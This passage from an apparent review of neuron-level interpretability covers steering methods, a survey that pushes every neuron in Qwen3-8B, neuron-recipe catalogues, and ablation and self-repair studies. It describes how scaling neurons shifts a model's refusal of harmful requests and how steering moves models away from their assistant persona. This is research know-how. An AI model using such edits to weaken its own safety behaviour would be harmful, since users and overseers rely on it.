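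The paper's own method, DPN-LE, is much more selective. It compares each neuron's average value on 1,000 high-trait and 1,000 low-trait texts, and keeps the neuron only if the difference is more than 0.8 within-group standard deviations and among the largest in the model. DPN-LE then adds 0.8 times the difference to the neuron's value to raise the trait, or subtracts it to lower the trait. For example, a neuron that averages 1.5 on extraverted text and 0.5 on introverted text would go up or down by 0.8.

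| | NPTI | DPN-LE |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons changed, on average | about 21,700 | about 710 |
| Trait score (out of 10) | 9.43 | 9.11 |
| Fluency (out of 10) | 9.86 | 9.08 |
| Mathematics, trait raised / lowered | −16.0 / −40.8 points | −10.3 / −5.1 points |
| Trivia, trait raised / lowered | −5.1 / −6.5 points | −6.2 / −8.2 points |

DPN-LE changed a thirtieth as many neurons as NPTI and reduced mathematics performance much less. But it reduced trivia performance slightly more, and its writing was less fluent. A variant that gives more weight to the most trait-specific neurons lost 4.0 points on trivia, compared with 5.9 for NPTI, though its fluency was no better. Changing fewer neurons doesn't guarantee less damage, since the damage also depends on which neurons the researcher changes and by how much.

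### A separate factor for every neuron

In *CANS*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) estimate the damage an intervention would do before choosing it. Their method scales every MLP neuron in a model (about 350,000 in Qwen3-4B) by its own factor, where a factor of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged.

To set the factors, they calculate two numbers for each neuron j. The first, g_j, is the benefit: how quickly certain target words become more likely as the neuron's factor rises above 1. For safety, the target words are the openings of refusals, such as "not ethical". The second, F_j, reflects the cost: how strongly a change in the factor alters the model's predictions on general text. If Δ_j is the neuron's factor minus 1, the problem is to

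maximize Σ g_j·Δ_j, while keeping ½ Σ F_j·Δ_j² within a fixed budget.

The solution gives each neuron the factor

1 + s · g_j / (F_j + λ)

Here s sets the overall strength, and the constant λ prevents extreme factors for neurons with a very small F_j. Suppose two neurons have the same benefit, but F_j + λ is four times as large for the second. If the first gets a factor of 1.6, the second gets 1.15. A neuron that makes the target words less likely gets a factor below 1, so CANS turns some neurons up and others down.

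The formula also shows why a method built to get results tends to use many neurons. The benefit grows in proportion to Δ, but the penalty grows with its square, so many small changes give more benefit than one large change for the same total penalty. With n neurons that are equally useful and carry equal penalties, each can change by 1/√n as much as a single neuron could, which makes the total benefit n × 1/√n = √n times as large. On this estimate, 10,000 neurons give 100 times the benefit of one. The estimate assumes that the neurons' effects simply add up, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores interactions between neurons.

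For safety and toxicity, they multiplied neurons' values by factors between 0.25 and 1.75. They measured ability as the average score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions.

| Unwanted behaviour | Model | Rate before → after | Ability before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | Qwen3-4B | 15.5% → 1.75% | 74.5 → 73.4 |
| Complying with harmful requests | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 14.0% → 1.0% | 68.9 → 65.3 |
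| Toxic text | Qwen3-4B | 19.2% → 1.0% | 74.5 → 75.0 |
| Toxic text | Llama-2-7B | 37.3% → 16.5% | 36.5 → 37.9 |
| False answers | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.75% → 0.75% | 73.1 → 73.0 |
| False answers | Qwen3-4B | 32.5% → 29.75% | 74.8 → 74.9 |

These results are for whichever strength reduced the unwanted behaviour most. None of the methods that Wu and colleagues compared helped much with Qwen3-4B's false answers, so that failure isn't specific to CANS. The near-perfect result on Llama-3.1 may partly reflect the model becoming more cautious, since for at least one question the method made the answer "I don't know" more likely.

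Their comparisons also show why steering scores should be reported alongside ability scores. AurA, a later method from Suau and others for reducing toxicity, cut Qwen3-4B's compliance with harmful requests to zero, but it also cut the model's ability score from 74.5 to 13.9. A model with so little ability left can't help with harmful requests. Wu and colleagues also tested a version of their own method that ignored the loss of ability and scaled a chosen subset of neurons by the same factor. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reduced harmful compliance about as well as CANS but left the model's ability score 5 points lower.

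Scaling may help limit the damage because it leaves inactive neurons inactive, whereas clamping refusal neurons would push the model towards refusing even while it solves a geometry problem.

### Output vectors as ready-made steering vectors

Researchers normally build a steering vector from labelled examples or train one. Shone and Dunlap view neurons as built-in steering vectors, so they took the simpler approach of looking for neurons that already had suitable output vectors, using either an AI agent or a simple similarity search. They report that these neurons steer a model "about as well as trained methods".

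They chose neurons by what each one contributes to the output as well as by what activates it. Choosing neurons only by what activates them could select one like the "John" neuron, whose output vector points away from the name. Checking the output as well would reveal this before anyone steers with the neuron.

Adding a neuron's output vector at every token bypasses the rest of the neuron, including the gate that controls when it is active. A successful result therefore shows how the vector affects the text, but not how much the model normally relies on that neuron.

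Another option is to train the model differently. In TopK language models, certain layers keep only their k largest values at each token and set the rest to zero. Raising a single neuron in these models can bring out a topic. These neurons are entries of a layer's output, not MLP values, but here an activation function acts on each one separately. The result shows that control through one neuron is possible in a transformer designed for it, but not how common it is in ordinary transformers.

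Sparse autoencoders offer a similar kind of sparsity for a model that is already trained. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used one to clamp a learned feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model then described itself as the bridge.

Prompting a model often works better than trained steering methods, so matching those methods is a modest result. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, compared ways of bringing out a concept in two Gemma 2 models. Prompting beat every other method, finetuning came second, and sparse autoencoders did poorly. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the benchmark underestimated sparse autoencoders and that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

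The personality experiments agree with AxBench. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, a carefully written prompt scored 9.35 for trait expression and 9.90 for fluency, close to NPTI's scores and better than both of DPN-LE's. A prompt is therefore enough for someone who only wants an extraverted chatbot. Raising neurons is more useful for learning what those neurons do, and Bau and colleagues' single tense neuron is more informative for that than the thousands that NPTI changes.

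## Pushing every neuron in a model, one at a time

In the experiments described so far, researchers started with a target (the present tense, birds or extraversion) and searched for neurons that would produce it. In October 2026, Joshua Fonseca Rivera published the *Neuron Persona Library*, a survey of neurons made without choosing a target for any of them. Fonseca Rivera pushed each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 MLP neurons up and then down, asked the model "Who are you?" each time and recorded the reply.

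Without a push, the model says it is Qwen, a large language model from Alibaba Cloud. With neuron 271 of layer 7 pushed up, it replied "I am a smallpox virus." In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9 percent), the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. The library lists these replies as personas. Another 35,074 replies were off topic.

The count includes two replies per neuron, one for each direction, so the personas come from between 17,110 and 34,220 neurons, or 3.9 to 7.7 percent of the total.

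### From a push to a label

Fonseca Rivera tested each neuron in each direction as follows:

1. Add the neuron's output vector to the residual stream after the neuron's layer, at a dose of 1.25.
2. Let the model reply, always choosing the most probable token, until it finishes, repeats itself exactly or reaches 160 tokens.
3. If the reply is incoherent, try again at a dose of 1.0, then 0.75, then 0.5. Keep the strongest coherent reply.
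4. Show the reply and the model's normal answer to Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's models. It assigns a category, a persona name, a description and scores from 0 to 10 for weirdness and coherence.

The third step is needed because neurons differ in how hard a researcher can push them. In Liu's terms, a neuron gives coherent control only if the dose that triggers the behaviour is lower than the dose at which the text collapses. A single fixed dose would be too weak to affect some replies and would ruin others.

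The model wrote 1,891,603 replies in the survey, about a million more than the number of neuron-direction pairs, because many pairs needed retries. Each pair could be retried at most three times, so at least 38 percent of pairs must have produced an incoherent reply at the first dose.

Because of this rule, the library combines replies from four doses, so the 3.9 percent is not the share of personas at any single dose. Each retry used the next dose down after the text came out incoherent, so many of the replies come from a model close to collapse. If a neuron produced a coherent persona at 1.25, the procedure stopped without testing whether a weaker push would have had the same effect.

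The effect of a push also depends on the question. "Who are you?" is easy to disrupt because the identity the model gives depends on a word or two near the start of its reply. Suppose a push raises the probability of "a" after "I am" to 45 percent, while "Qwen" stays at 50. The reply still begins "I am Qwen", and the survey records no change. A slightly stronger push makes "a" the more likely word, and the model then has to follow it with a description of itself. If the push also favours words about disease, the model may call itself a virus and write the rest of its answer to match.

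A persona reply is therefore weak evidence of a persona neuron. Neuron 271 might bring up disease in any text, and the question might then turn that topic into an identity. Fonseca Rivera lists the use of a single prompt as a limitation and notes that a neuron may act differently on other prompts.

### How reliable the replies and labels are

No person has checked the judge's labels. Because personas are rare, even a small error rate among the other 850,516 replies could substantially inflate their count. If the judge wrongly labelled 1 percent of those replies as personas, it would add about 8,500 false personas, a quarter of the library's total. The real error rate may be much lower, since many replies probably resemble the normal answer and are easy to classify. Someone could estimate it by reading a few hundred randomly chosen replies from each category. Errors in judging coherence could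 also change which dose's reply the library keeps.

The same prompt and push can produce different replies. A graphics processor usually handles several prompts together in a batch, and a different batch layout can change the order in which it adds numbers. This causes tiny rounding differences, which can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks higher, and the rest of the reply may then differ. Under strong pushes, about a third of replies changed when only the batch changed.

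The clearest personas were more stable. Fonseca Rivera reran 580 of them in three batch layouts, and 536 (92 percent) reproduced. If the same rate applied to all 34,220 personas, about 2,600 would fail to reproduce. The actual number is probably higher, because less clear personas are likely to reproduce less often.

Reproducing a reply in this way rules out a rounding accident, but it doesn't reveal much about the neuron. The model makes no random choices in this survey, so even a meaningless vector would tend to produce the same odd reply each time. Finding out what the neuron does requires testing it with different prompts.

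### Base rates and striking examples

A hand-picked example shows that an effect is possible. If someone posts a neuron that makes a chatbot say it is a virus, readers can't tell how many neurons the person tried first, or whether one neuron in ten would do something similar or one in a million. Pushing every neuron gives the base rate. For Qwen3-8B, with this prompt and procedure, about one push in 26 yields a persona.

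At that rate, someone who tries 18 neuron-direction pairs at random has about an even chance of finding at least one persona, and someone who tries 100 has a 98 percent chance. So finding a single persona is, by itself, no reason to think that the neuron is unusual or that the search method was good.

Rarer replies seem more impressive, but a survey of this size will contain many of them as well.

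| How often a push gives such a reply | Expected number in 20 trials | Expected number in 884,736 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 26 (the library's persona rate) | 0.8 | 34,220 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 885 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | 0.9 |

Each push is different, and some will happen to make the opening of this answer strange. If one arbitrary push in 100,000 produced a reply as vivid as the smallpox virus one, the survey would contain about nine such replies even if none of the neurons had anything to do with identity. Visitors can sort the library by weirdness, which puts these replies at the top.

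The striking replies may not all be flukes, and neuron 271 may well have a consistent connection with disease. But the reply that drew attention to it can't also serve as the test, because a large search would have turned up some striking reply anyway. It is better to use the survey to pick candidate neurons, then test them on new prompts alongside neurons chosen at random. If neuron 271 has a general effect, disease should also come up when the model writes about gardening or trains. Most of the effect will disappear if the original reply depended on a coincidence between one vector and one prompt.

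Because the survey includes every neuron, it also allows comparisons that examples can't support. Anyone can check whether personas are more common in some layers than in others, or compare one neuron with the rest of its layer. Neurons picked at random from the library can serve as a control.

### Pushes that belong to no neuron

The library's most important omission is a set of equally large pushes along random directions. Comparing neurons can show which ones are unusual, but not whether pushing along a neuron's output vector differs from pushing equally hard in a random direction. If about 4 percent of random vectors also made Qwen3-8B adopt another identity, the 3.9 percent found for neurons would mostly reflect how the model reacts to a hard push. If only 0.1 percent of random vectors did so, the neurons' output vectors would have to contain something that random ones lack.

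The experiment would take little compute. For each layer, a researcher would draw random vectors, scale them to the same doses and follow the same procedure, including the retries and the judge. If the true rate were near 4 percent, about 5,700 random pushes, less than 1 percent of the number in the survey, would be enough to measure it to within half a percentage point.

*Many Are My Names* (2026) includes a control of this kind, though for sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. The researchers drew 50 random directions per layer and sampled each one's strength from the peak activations of real features. They tested each direction with 12 prompts and 72 generations. A direction passed only if it affected more than 10 of the 12 generations in at least two groups.

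Some random directions passed. The researchers write that almost any direction causes some visible changes if the push is large enough, and that random directions can produce effects that fit one of their categories. But random pushes did not reproduce the features that bring out the model's usual Assistant character, or a pattern in which storytelling and Assistant features worked against each other.

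So a specific kind of change can be good evidence that a direction means something, but a visible change alone is poor evidence. The persona category in the *Neuron Persona Library* falls between the two, since it's narrower than "the reply changed" but covers everything from viruses to people.

The number of random vectors a study needs depends on its question. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five, each the same length as the steering vector it was compared with. For the study's original answer format, the average effect stayed between 4.84 and 5.06 standardized units, whichever of the five was used for comparison. Five can be enough to judge a known vector across many test questions, but estimating how often random vectors produce personas on one prompt takes thousands, because each vector gives only one result.

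Random directions may also be too weak a control. A model's later layers probably respond strongly to some directions in the residual stream and weakly to many others. Neurons' output vectors may tend to point in the first kind of direction because they were trained together with those layers. A stricter control would add up the output vectors of many neurons from the same layer, with random signs, and scale the sum to the right length. The result would be more like the layer's usual output, but it wouldn't represent any one neuron.

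#### Leaving the Assistant behind

Many of the personas might have a simpler common cause, which is that pushing a neuron moves the model away from its default Assistant character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) compared the internal states of several models as they played many different characters. The direction along which these states varied most corresponded to how close a model was to its default Assistant character. Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to identify as other entities, and extreme pushes often gave them a mystical, theatrical style. Anthropic's *assistant axis*, a post on the same research, lists evaluator, consultant and analyst among the roles at the Assistant end, and ghost, hermit and leviathan among those at the other.

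If Qwen3-8B has a similar direction, a neuron could produce a persona just by moving the model away from the Assistant. Other parts of the model could supply the new identity, so the neuron's vector wouldn't need to specify it. Thousands of neurons might then produce different characters for the same reason. A researcher could test this by measuring whether the output vectors of persona neurons point further away from the Assistant than those of other neurons.

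This possibility makes the stricter control more useful. Qwen3-8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so only about 1.6 percent of a random vector's length typically lies along any given direction. Random vectors would barely move the model along the Assistant direction, so they might produce few personas even if the neurons that do produce them have nothing in common except that they move the model along that direction.

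### Searches in other models

A model trained on old texts may normally identify itself as human. In *Who does Talkie say it is when you change one neuron?*, Benjamin Breen adapted Fonseca Rivera's method to Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text written before 1931. Talkie often introduces itself as a person with a profession even when no neuron is pushed, so Breen warns that the number of personas alone doesn't measure an intervention's effect. The *Neuron Persona Library*, which also covers Talkie, counts an ordinary person as that model's normal answer.

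Breen began with 400 of Talkie's 547,840 MLP neurons, ten chosen at random from each layer, and pushed each one in both directions. A random sample can estimate a base rate with a small fraction of the work of a full survey. The next stage, a search for interesting results, concentrated on the layers that looked most promising and covered another 5,984 neuron directions and 1,668 trials with pairs of neurons. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, picked out 42 discoveries based on how surprising, specific and readable they were.

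Breen's collection includes an Egyptian sin-cleanser, a water-hen and Rebellion personified. Breen points out that the 42 discoveries can't show how common such replies are, because the later search favoured promising layers and the discoveries were the most surprising results. To check the finds, Breen required the main finalists to produce their replies again in fresh runs and tested selected neurons on two other prompts. The site describes a surprising first-person sentence as "a lead for follow-up, not confirmation of a stable identity".

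In *These neurons control territorial claims*, Benson maps which country Qwen3.5-4B, a smaller and newer Qwen model, names as the owner of various regions, and which regions it treats as disputed. Visitors to the interactive map can choose one of 14 neurons and see how the answers change when Benson pushes it up or down. Benson concludes that one can trace the model's geopolitical claims to specific neurons.

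The map supports the weaker conclusion that pushing these neurons can change some of the claims. Qwen3.5-4B has 294,912 MLP neurons, and many others might change the same answers at the same dose, especially for regions where the model is already nearly undecided. The page also presents ten "revealing prompts", which Benson chose to make a neuron's influence visible. Such prompts help illustrate an effect but exaggerate how often it occurs.

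### Catalogues of neuron recipes

Other people share recipes for pushing single neurons, with the direction and strength to use. Neuronary is a public catalogue of these recipes, which have names such as "Sleepy" and "Second Guesser". Lyra's neuron-explorer is a tool for making such pushes, with the strength adjusted for the length of each neuron's output vector.

The selection problem is worse for a catalogue than for a full survey. A list of successes omits the neurons that did nothing, so readers can't work out a base rate from it. Contributors may also have tried several prompts and doses for each neuron before finding a combination that worked.

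Several people checked published recipes soon after they began to circulate. In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) cite three reports from 25 and 26 October 2026: N. Watson's *Persona neurons, pushed hard* and *What steering demos measure*, and Martin Bowling's *I audited the viral Qwen neuron zoo*. They say these replications show that many recipes are fragile or nonspecific. The effects varied with the dose, the test setting, and quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory). Chawla and Dhiman also cite Watson's observation that a neuron's effect needn't follow a single descriptive label.

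They tried four Neuronary recipes, then searched for a neuron of their own that would make a chat character more emotionally distant. They used Qwen3.5-4B and told it to play a person texting a friend.

| Recipe | Neuron | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | Layer 21, neuron 9052 | Inserted words such as "partner" |
| Sleepy | Layer 19, neuron 4699 | Brought in sleep-related content |
| Second Guesser | Layer 11, neuron 1807 | Repeated the prompt or dropped the character |
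| Secret obsession | Layer 19, neuron 5580 | Repetitive, incoherent text |

None of the four recipes gave the character the guarded but warm manner that Chawla and Dhiman wanted, though this was a demanding test because nobody had published the recipes for that purpose. "Partner" and "Sleepy" did introduce topics or individual words that fit their names, but not the matching attitudes. The other two did not produce the behaviour their names suggest, but Chawla and Dhiman don't report testing them at a range of doses, and "Secret obsession" might have worked at a lower one.

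Copying a recipe's dose exactly may not reproduce the original push. Chawla and Dhiman calculate doses much as Lyra does, but they measure the typical length of the residual stream on a different passage of text. If that length is 80 on one passage and 100 on another, a dose of 0.5 adds a vector of length 40 on the first and 50 on the second. For a neuron close to the point of collapse, that difference could determine whether the recipe works. A recipe that others can check therefore needs to include the reference passage or the raw value added to the neuron, along with the prompt and the model's precision.

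## What happens when neurons are switched off

Raising a neuron's activation doesn't show whether the model normally relies on that neuron, since it may usually get the same result another way. To find out, researchers ablate the neuron, or switch it off, and look for things the model can no longer do. They usually find little change, which could mean that the neuron doesn't matter but could also have other causes.

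### The sentiment network without its sentiment unit

When Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the sentiment unit from the sentiment classifier's inputs, the classifier lost almost no accuracy, and in some cases it may even have improved. The classifier also did better with 100 randomly chosen units than with the sentiment unit alone. A random set of 100 has only a 2.4 percent chance of including the sentiment unit.

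A hundred units that each classified sentiment correctly only 55 percent of the time could together match the sentiment unit's 88.5 percent accuracy on the Treebank, if their errors were independent and normally distributed. Real units make overlapping errors, so each would have to be somewhat more accurate than that. Even so, the network can contain plenty of information about sentiment without having a second unit accurate enough to notice.

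We learn less from these results about how the network works, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the classifier. By the end of a review, the unit has already influenced the other 4,095 through the LSTM's loop, so they may carry some of its information. A stricter test would hold the unit at zero for every byte the network reads and then fit a new classifier. Neither test would show whether the network needs the unit to write a negative review.

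### Selective units in image networks

The sentiment unit attracted attention because it was selective, with clearly different values for positive and negative reviews. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether selective units matter more than others when someone removes them. They worked with networks that classify images, and measured each unit's selectivity as

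(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average value on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 on pictures of the digit seven and 1 on other digits scores 0.5. A unit that is active only on sevens scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues zeroed units one at a time and measured how much worse the network did on test images. In the larger networks, a unit was a feature map, which holds one detector's values across the whole image. For handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing a selective unit tended to do less damage. Most of that negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship. In a much larger network trained on ImageNet,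 selective units again mattered no more than others.

Measuring damage by overall accuracy understates the importance of selective units a little. Zeroing a unit that is active only on sevens can't affect any other digit, so if its removal lowers accuracy on sevens by 10 points, overall accuracy falls by only about 1 point. Removing a less selective unit can lower accuracy on every digit. So although the experiment found that selective units were no more important on average, one could still matter a great deal for its own class. Morcos and colleagues also note that they measured selectivity for whole classes, not for smaller features such as a texture.

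Researchers found that better networks depend less on any single unit. They trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, then zeroed more and more units in each. The five that did best on new images lost less accuracy than the five that did worst. Networks that had to memorize random labels were especially fragile. If the same is true of language models, a well-trained model should lose little when a researcher removes one neuron, even one with a clear function.

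### Removing most of the values at once

Language models can tolerate much larger removals if researchers choose the right values to remove. Tigges and colleagues zeroed the weakest 92.2 percent of values in a model's expert layers, and its loss rose by only 2.9 percent. Loss is higher when a model gives less probability to the token that actually comes next. If the loss had been 2 in the usual units, the rise would mean the model typically gave the correct token about 6 percent less probability than before.

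In this kind of model, each layer contains many small MLPs called experts. A router picks a few of them for each token, and one shared expert runs every time. The 92.2 percent figure covers only the chosen experts, which have 4,096 neurons between them at each layer. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest values and left the shared expert on. inneratom-ai calculates that, with the shared expert included, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons instead of 7.8 percent. If all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs only 12 percent of them to stay within the same loss.

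The selection starts afresh at every token, so a neuron that is too weak to keep at one token may be among the strongest at the next. Neither figure therefore means that the model could permanently do without four fifths of its neurons. The zeroed values were also the small ones, which add little to the residual stream. The result shows that only a minority of neurons do much at any given token, but it doesn't show what happens when one of them is switched off.

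Another experiment by Tigges and colleagues suggests that the strong values do matter. They ablated a neuron, then replaced its strong values with estimates from a judge model that had been given a short description of the neuron. The estimates repaired 73 percent of the damage that this method could have repaired. The ablation therefore did some damage, but the percentage doesn't show how much.

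### Facts that survive the loss of a neuron

Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off and checked whether the model still got a fact right, which is a more specific test than measuring average loss. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get the fact wrong, and most of those neurons represented concepts related to it. Shone and Dunlap conclude that the model recalls a fact through several paths, each of which a person can interpret.

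The "John" neuron, which contributes to the model's answer about the fourth Gospel, shows how ablation can mislead. If other neurons also promote "John", or promote apostles or biblical names in general, the model can still answer correctly without it. Someone who tested the neuron only by removing it could easily conclude that it had nothing to do with the Gospel.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Neurons in different layers can therefore easily duplicate each other's effects. For example, a neuron in layer 15 and another in layer 28 can push towards the same word by adding similar vectors.

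### Self-repair

A model can also lose less than expected because its later parts change what they do once an earlier part is missing. Researchers call this self-repair. It happens as follows:

1. A component, such as a neuron or an attention layer, adds a vector to the residual stream. This vector raises the logit of some word, the score that the model converts into a probability. The amount by which it does so by itself is the component's direct effect.
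2. A researcher removes the component. If nothing else changed, the word's logit would fall by the direct effect.
3. Later layers receive a different residual stream from usual, so their outputs change too.
4. The logit ends up falling by less than the direct effect, and the difference is the self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, write this as

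self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect

If a component contributes 0.5 to the correct word's logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

#### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They removed one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it gave on a different prompt. In one example, when they removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more than usual to the correct answer. The effect is named after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

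Compensation was strongest in the middle of the model, where changes in later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. When layer 23 of 32 was removed, its direct effect explained 92 percent of the variance in how much the rest of the model compensated. McGrath and colleagues' model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They therefore ruled out an earlier suggestion, that models learn self-repair from dropout, as a general explanation.

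Some of this compensation came from weaker suppression rather than from other layers taking over. Many late MLP layers lower the logit of the word that the model currently favours. When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer that promoted the word, these MLPs lowered its logit less. At layer 23, this effect accounted for nearly all the compensation.

#### Redundancy, backup and erasure

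Removing a component can have little effect in three distinct situations. Suppose that component A adds 2 to the logit of "Paris", and that one other component also affects that logit. The arrows show what happens when a researcher removes A.

| Situation | A | Other component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy: the other component already promotes "Paris" | 2 → 0 | 2 → 2 | 4 → 2 |
| Backup: the other component promotes "Paris" only when A is missing | 2 → 0 | 0 → 1.5 | 2 → 1.5 |
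| Erasure: the other component partly cancels whatever A adds | 2 → 0 | −1.4 → 0 | 0.6 → 0 |

Redundancy involves no self-repair. The logit falls by the full 2, but "Paris" may remain the most likely word because the other component was already promoting it. The facts that Shone and Dunlap studied may often survive this way, although counting the neurons needed to break a fact can't distinguish redundancy from backup.

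The formula gives a self-repair of 1.5 for backup and 1.4 for erasure, but in erasure nothing has replaced A. After the cancellation, A contributed only 0.6, which the ablation measured correctly and the direct effect of 2 overstated. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to record what the other components contribute before and after the removal. To detect redundancy, the researcher also has to remove both components together.

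#### Where the repair comes from

McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers and used only factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer) and used ordinary text, including a million tokens for the model Pythia-1B. They found self-repair in many late heads across several model families, but it was partial and erratic. For the same head, the compensation could be near zero at one token and larger than the original effect at another, in which case the model did better without the head.

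Some of the repair involved no other component at all. A transformer divides the final residual stream by a number proportional to its length before computing the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything else in the stream counts for more. If S is that number before the removal and S′ is the number after it, then for a head with nothing after it

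change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first part is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2 percent change in length offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across many layers, this mechanism offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

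MLP neurons accounted for much of the remaining repair. In most cases, a few neurons in the last MLP layer had been lowering the correct word's logit and lowered it less once the head was switched off. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in that layer, the most helpful one offset at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases examined. The neurons involved varied by prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful at more than 16 percent of tokens. Researchers therefore can't prevent the repair by also switching off a fixed set of neurons.

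*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect between neighbouring layers during normal operation. In five of the seven model families examined, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous one has just added. Llama 3 and Qwen2 are among the five, but GPT-2 is not. The average cosine similarity between what two neighbouring layers add is about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions and 0 means right angles.

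To check that one layer responds to the other, Patrawala and colleagues varied the previous layer's contribution to the next from zero to double the normal amount. The next layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer often added a vector pointing in the same direction as the missing one, particularly early in the model. They warn that this last effect may have a separate cause, since the contribution is never missing in normal use.

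The reversal also depends on direction. Along some of the strongest directions in what a layer adds, the next layer cancels almost everything, while along others it adds about half as much again. A neuron whose output vector points in a cancelled direction might therefore have a visible effect for only one layer. Removing it would then change the final text very little, whatever the neuron represented.

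None of these studies measured self-repair after removing a single MLP neuron, which is a much smaller change than removing a head or a layer. The part of the repair due to length is probably smaller for neurons, because a neuron's output vector is usually nearly perpendicular to the stream and removing it hardly changes the stream's length. The other mechanisms depend on what later layers respond to, so they could also apply to neurons.

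It is unclear why a model would make up for missing parts, since nobody removes them in normal use. Rushing and Nanda discuss the idea that each layer treats the current state as a rough guess and improves it. On this view, if an earlier layer hasn't done some job, a later layer capable of the same job can detect that from the residual stream and do it instead. They also found evidence against this idea, since some kinds of attention head don't seem to get repaired. They suspect that part of what looks like repair is a by-product of putting the model into states that no text would produce.

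### Zero, the average or a borrowed value

The size of an ablation's effect also depends on which number replaces the neuron's own value. Morcos and colleagues compared zero with the average in their CIFAR-10 networks, and used zero throughout because it did significantly less damage. Rushing and Nanda, however, recommend avoiding zero. They took the tokens where one attention head in Pythia-160M contributed most, and counted how often removing the head shortened the residual stream and so amplified everything else in it.

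| Replacement for the head's output | Tokens at which the stream became shorter |
|---|---|
| Zero | 100% |
| The head's average output | 98.75% |
| The head's output on other text | 90.66% |

Zeroing also had a larger effect. Zeroing another head in the same model sometimes raised the correct word's logit, even though that head had been promoting the word.

These findings are compatible if the best replacement is whatever is normal for the component. For example, a ReLU neuron that has the value 10 at 5 percent of tokens and 0 at the rest has an average of 0.5. Zeroing it changes its value at only 5 percent of tokens. Setting it to its average changes its value at every token and adds a little of its concept where it doesn't belong. Across thousands of neurons, those small additions could do real harm. An attention head's output, however, is hardly ever zero, so zeroing it also removes the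 part that is present on almost any text, which later layers have adapted to during training.

For the gated neurons in current models, the choice between setting a neuron to zero and setting it to its average may often matter less, because their values can be positive or negative and the average can be close to zero. If a neuron's average is clearly not zero, it makes sense to report both results.

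A value borrowed from other text is one the component really does produce, but the results are noisy because they depend on which value is borrowed. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for each removal and still saw large differences between the results from different prompts.

### When removing very little does a great deal

Switching off one neuron usually has little effect, but there are exceptions. In *The Emergence of Number and Syntax Units in LSTM Language Models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) tested whether an LSTM could make verbs agree with their subjects. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the network has to remember that "keys" is plural, although the nearest noun is singular. They zeroed each of the network's 1,300 units in turn. Only two had a large effect on agreement when other words separated the subject from the verb, one for singular subjects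 and the other for plural ones.

Other units also encoded grammatical number, but only over short distances, so they could not compensate when the verb came late. But such sentences are a small part of ordinary text, so the average loss over a large sample would probably have risen very little. A researcher who ablates a neuron and measures only average loss could therefore miss an important function.

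The most extreme exception involves switching off only part of a neuron. Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that setting just one of a model's billions of weights to zero can leave it unable to write sensible text. Its perplexity rose about a thousandfold, and its accuracy on standard tests fell to the level of guessing. These "super weights" are in the down-projection of an early MLP layer, so each is one entry in a neuron's output vector.

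A super weight produces one extremely large number that persists through the later layers, but it has no topic or style. Without it, the model gives far too much probability to common words such as "the". Removing it shows that the model can't work without that large number, but doesn't show what the neuron represents. A researcher who saw only the broken text could easily mistake a part that everything depends on for the source of the topic the model had been writing about.

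Switching off enough of the right neurons can also steer what a model writes. In *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer*, Lai, Hangya and Fraser (2024) wanted models to rewrite sentences in another style, for example to make informal ones formal. Models tend to copy much of the original wording. Lai and colleagues switched off the neurons that were active for the original style but not for the new one, which made words in the new style more likely. This worked better than Suau and colleagues' attempt to remove a concept by zeroing its expert units, possibly because the model only had to choose between two ways of saying the same thing, so weakening one was enough to favour the other.

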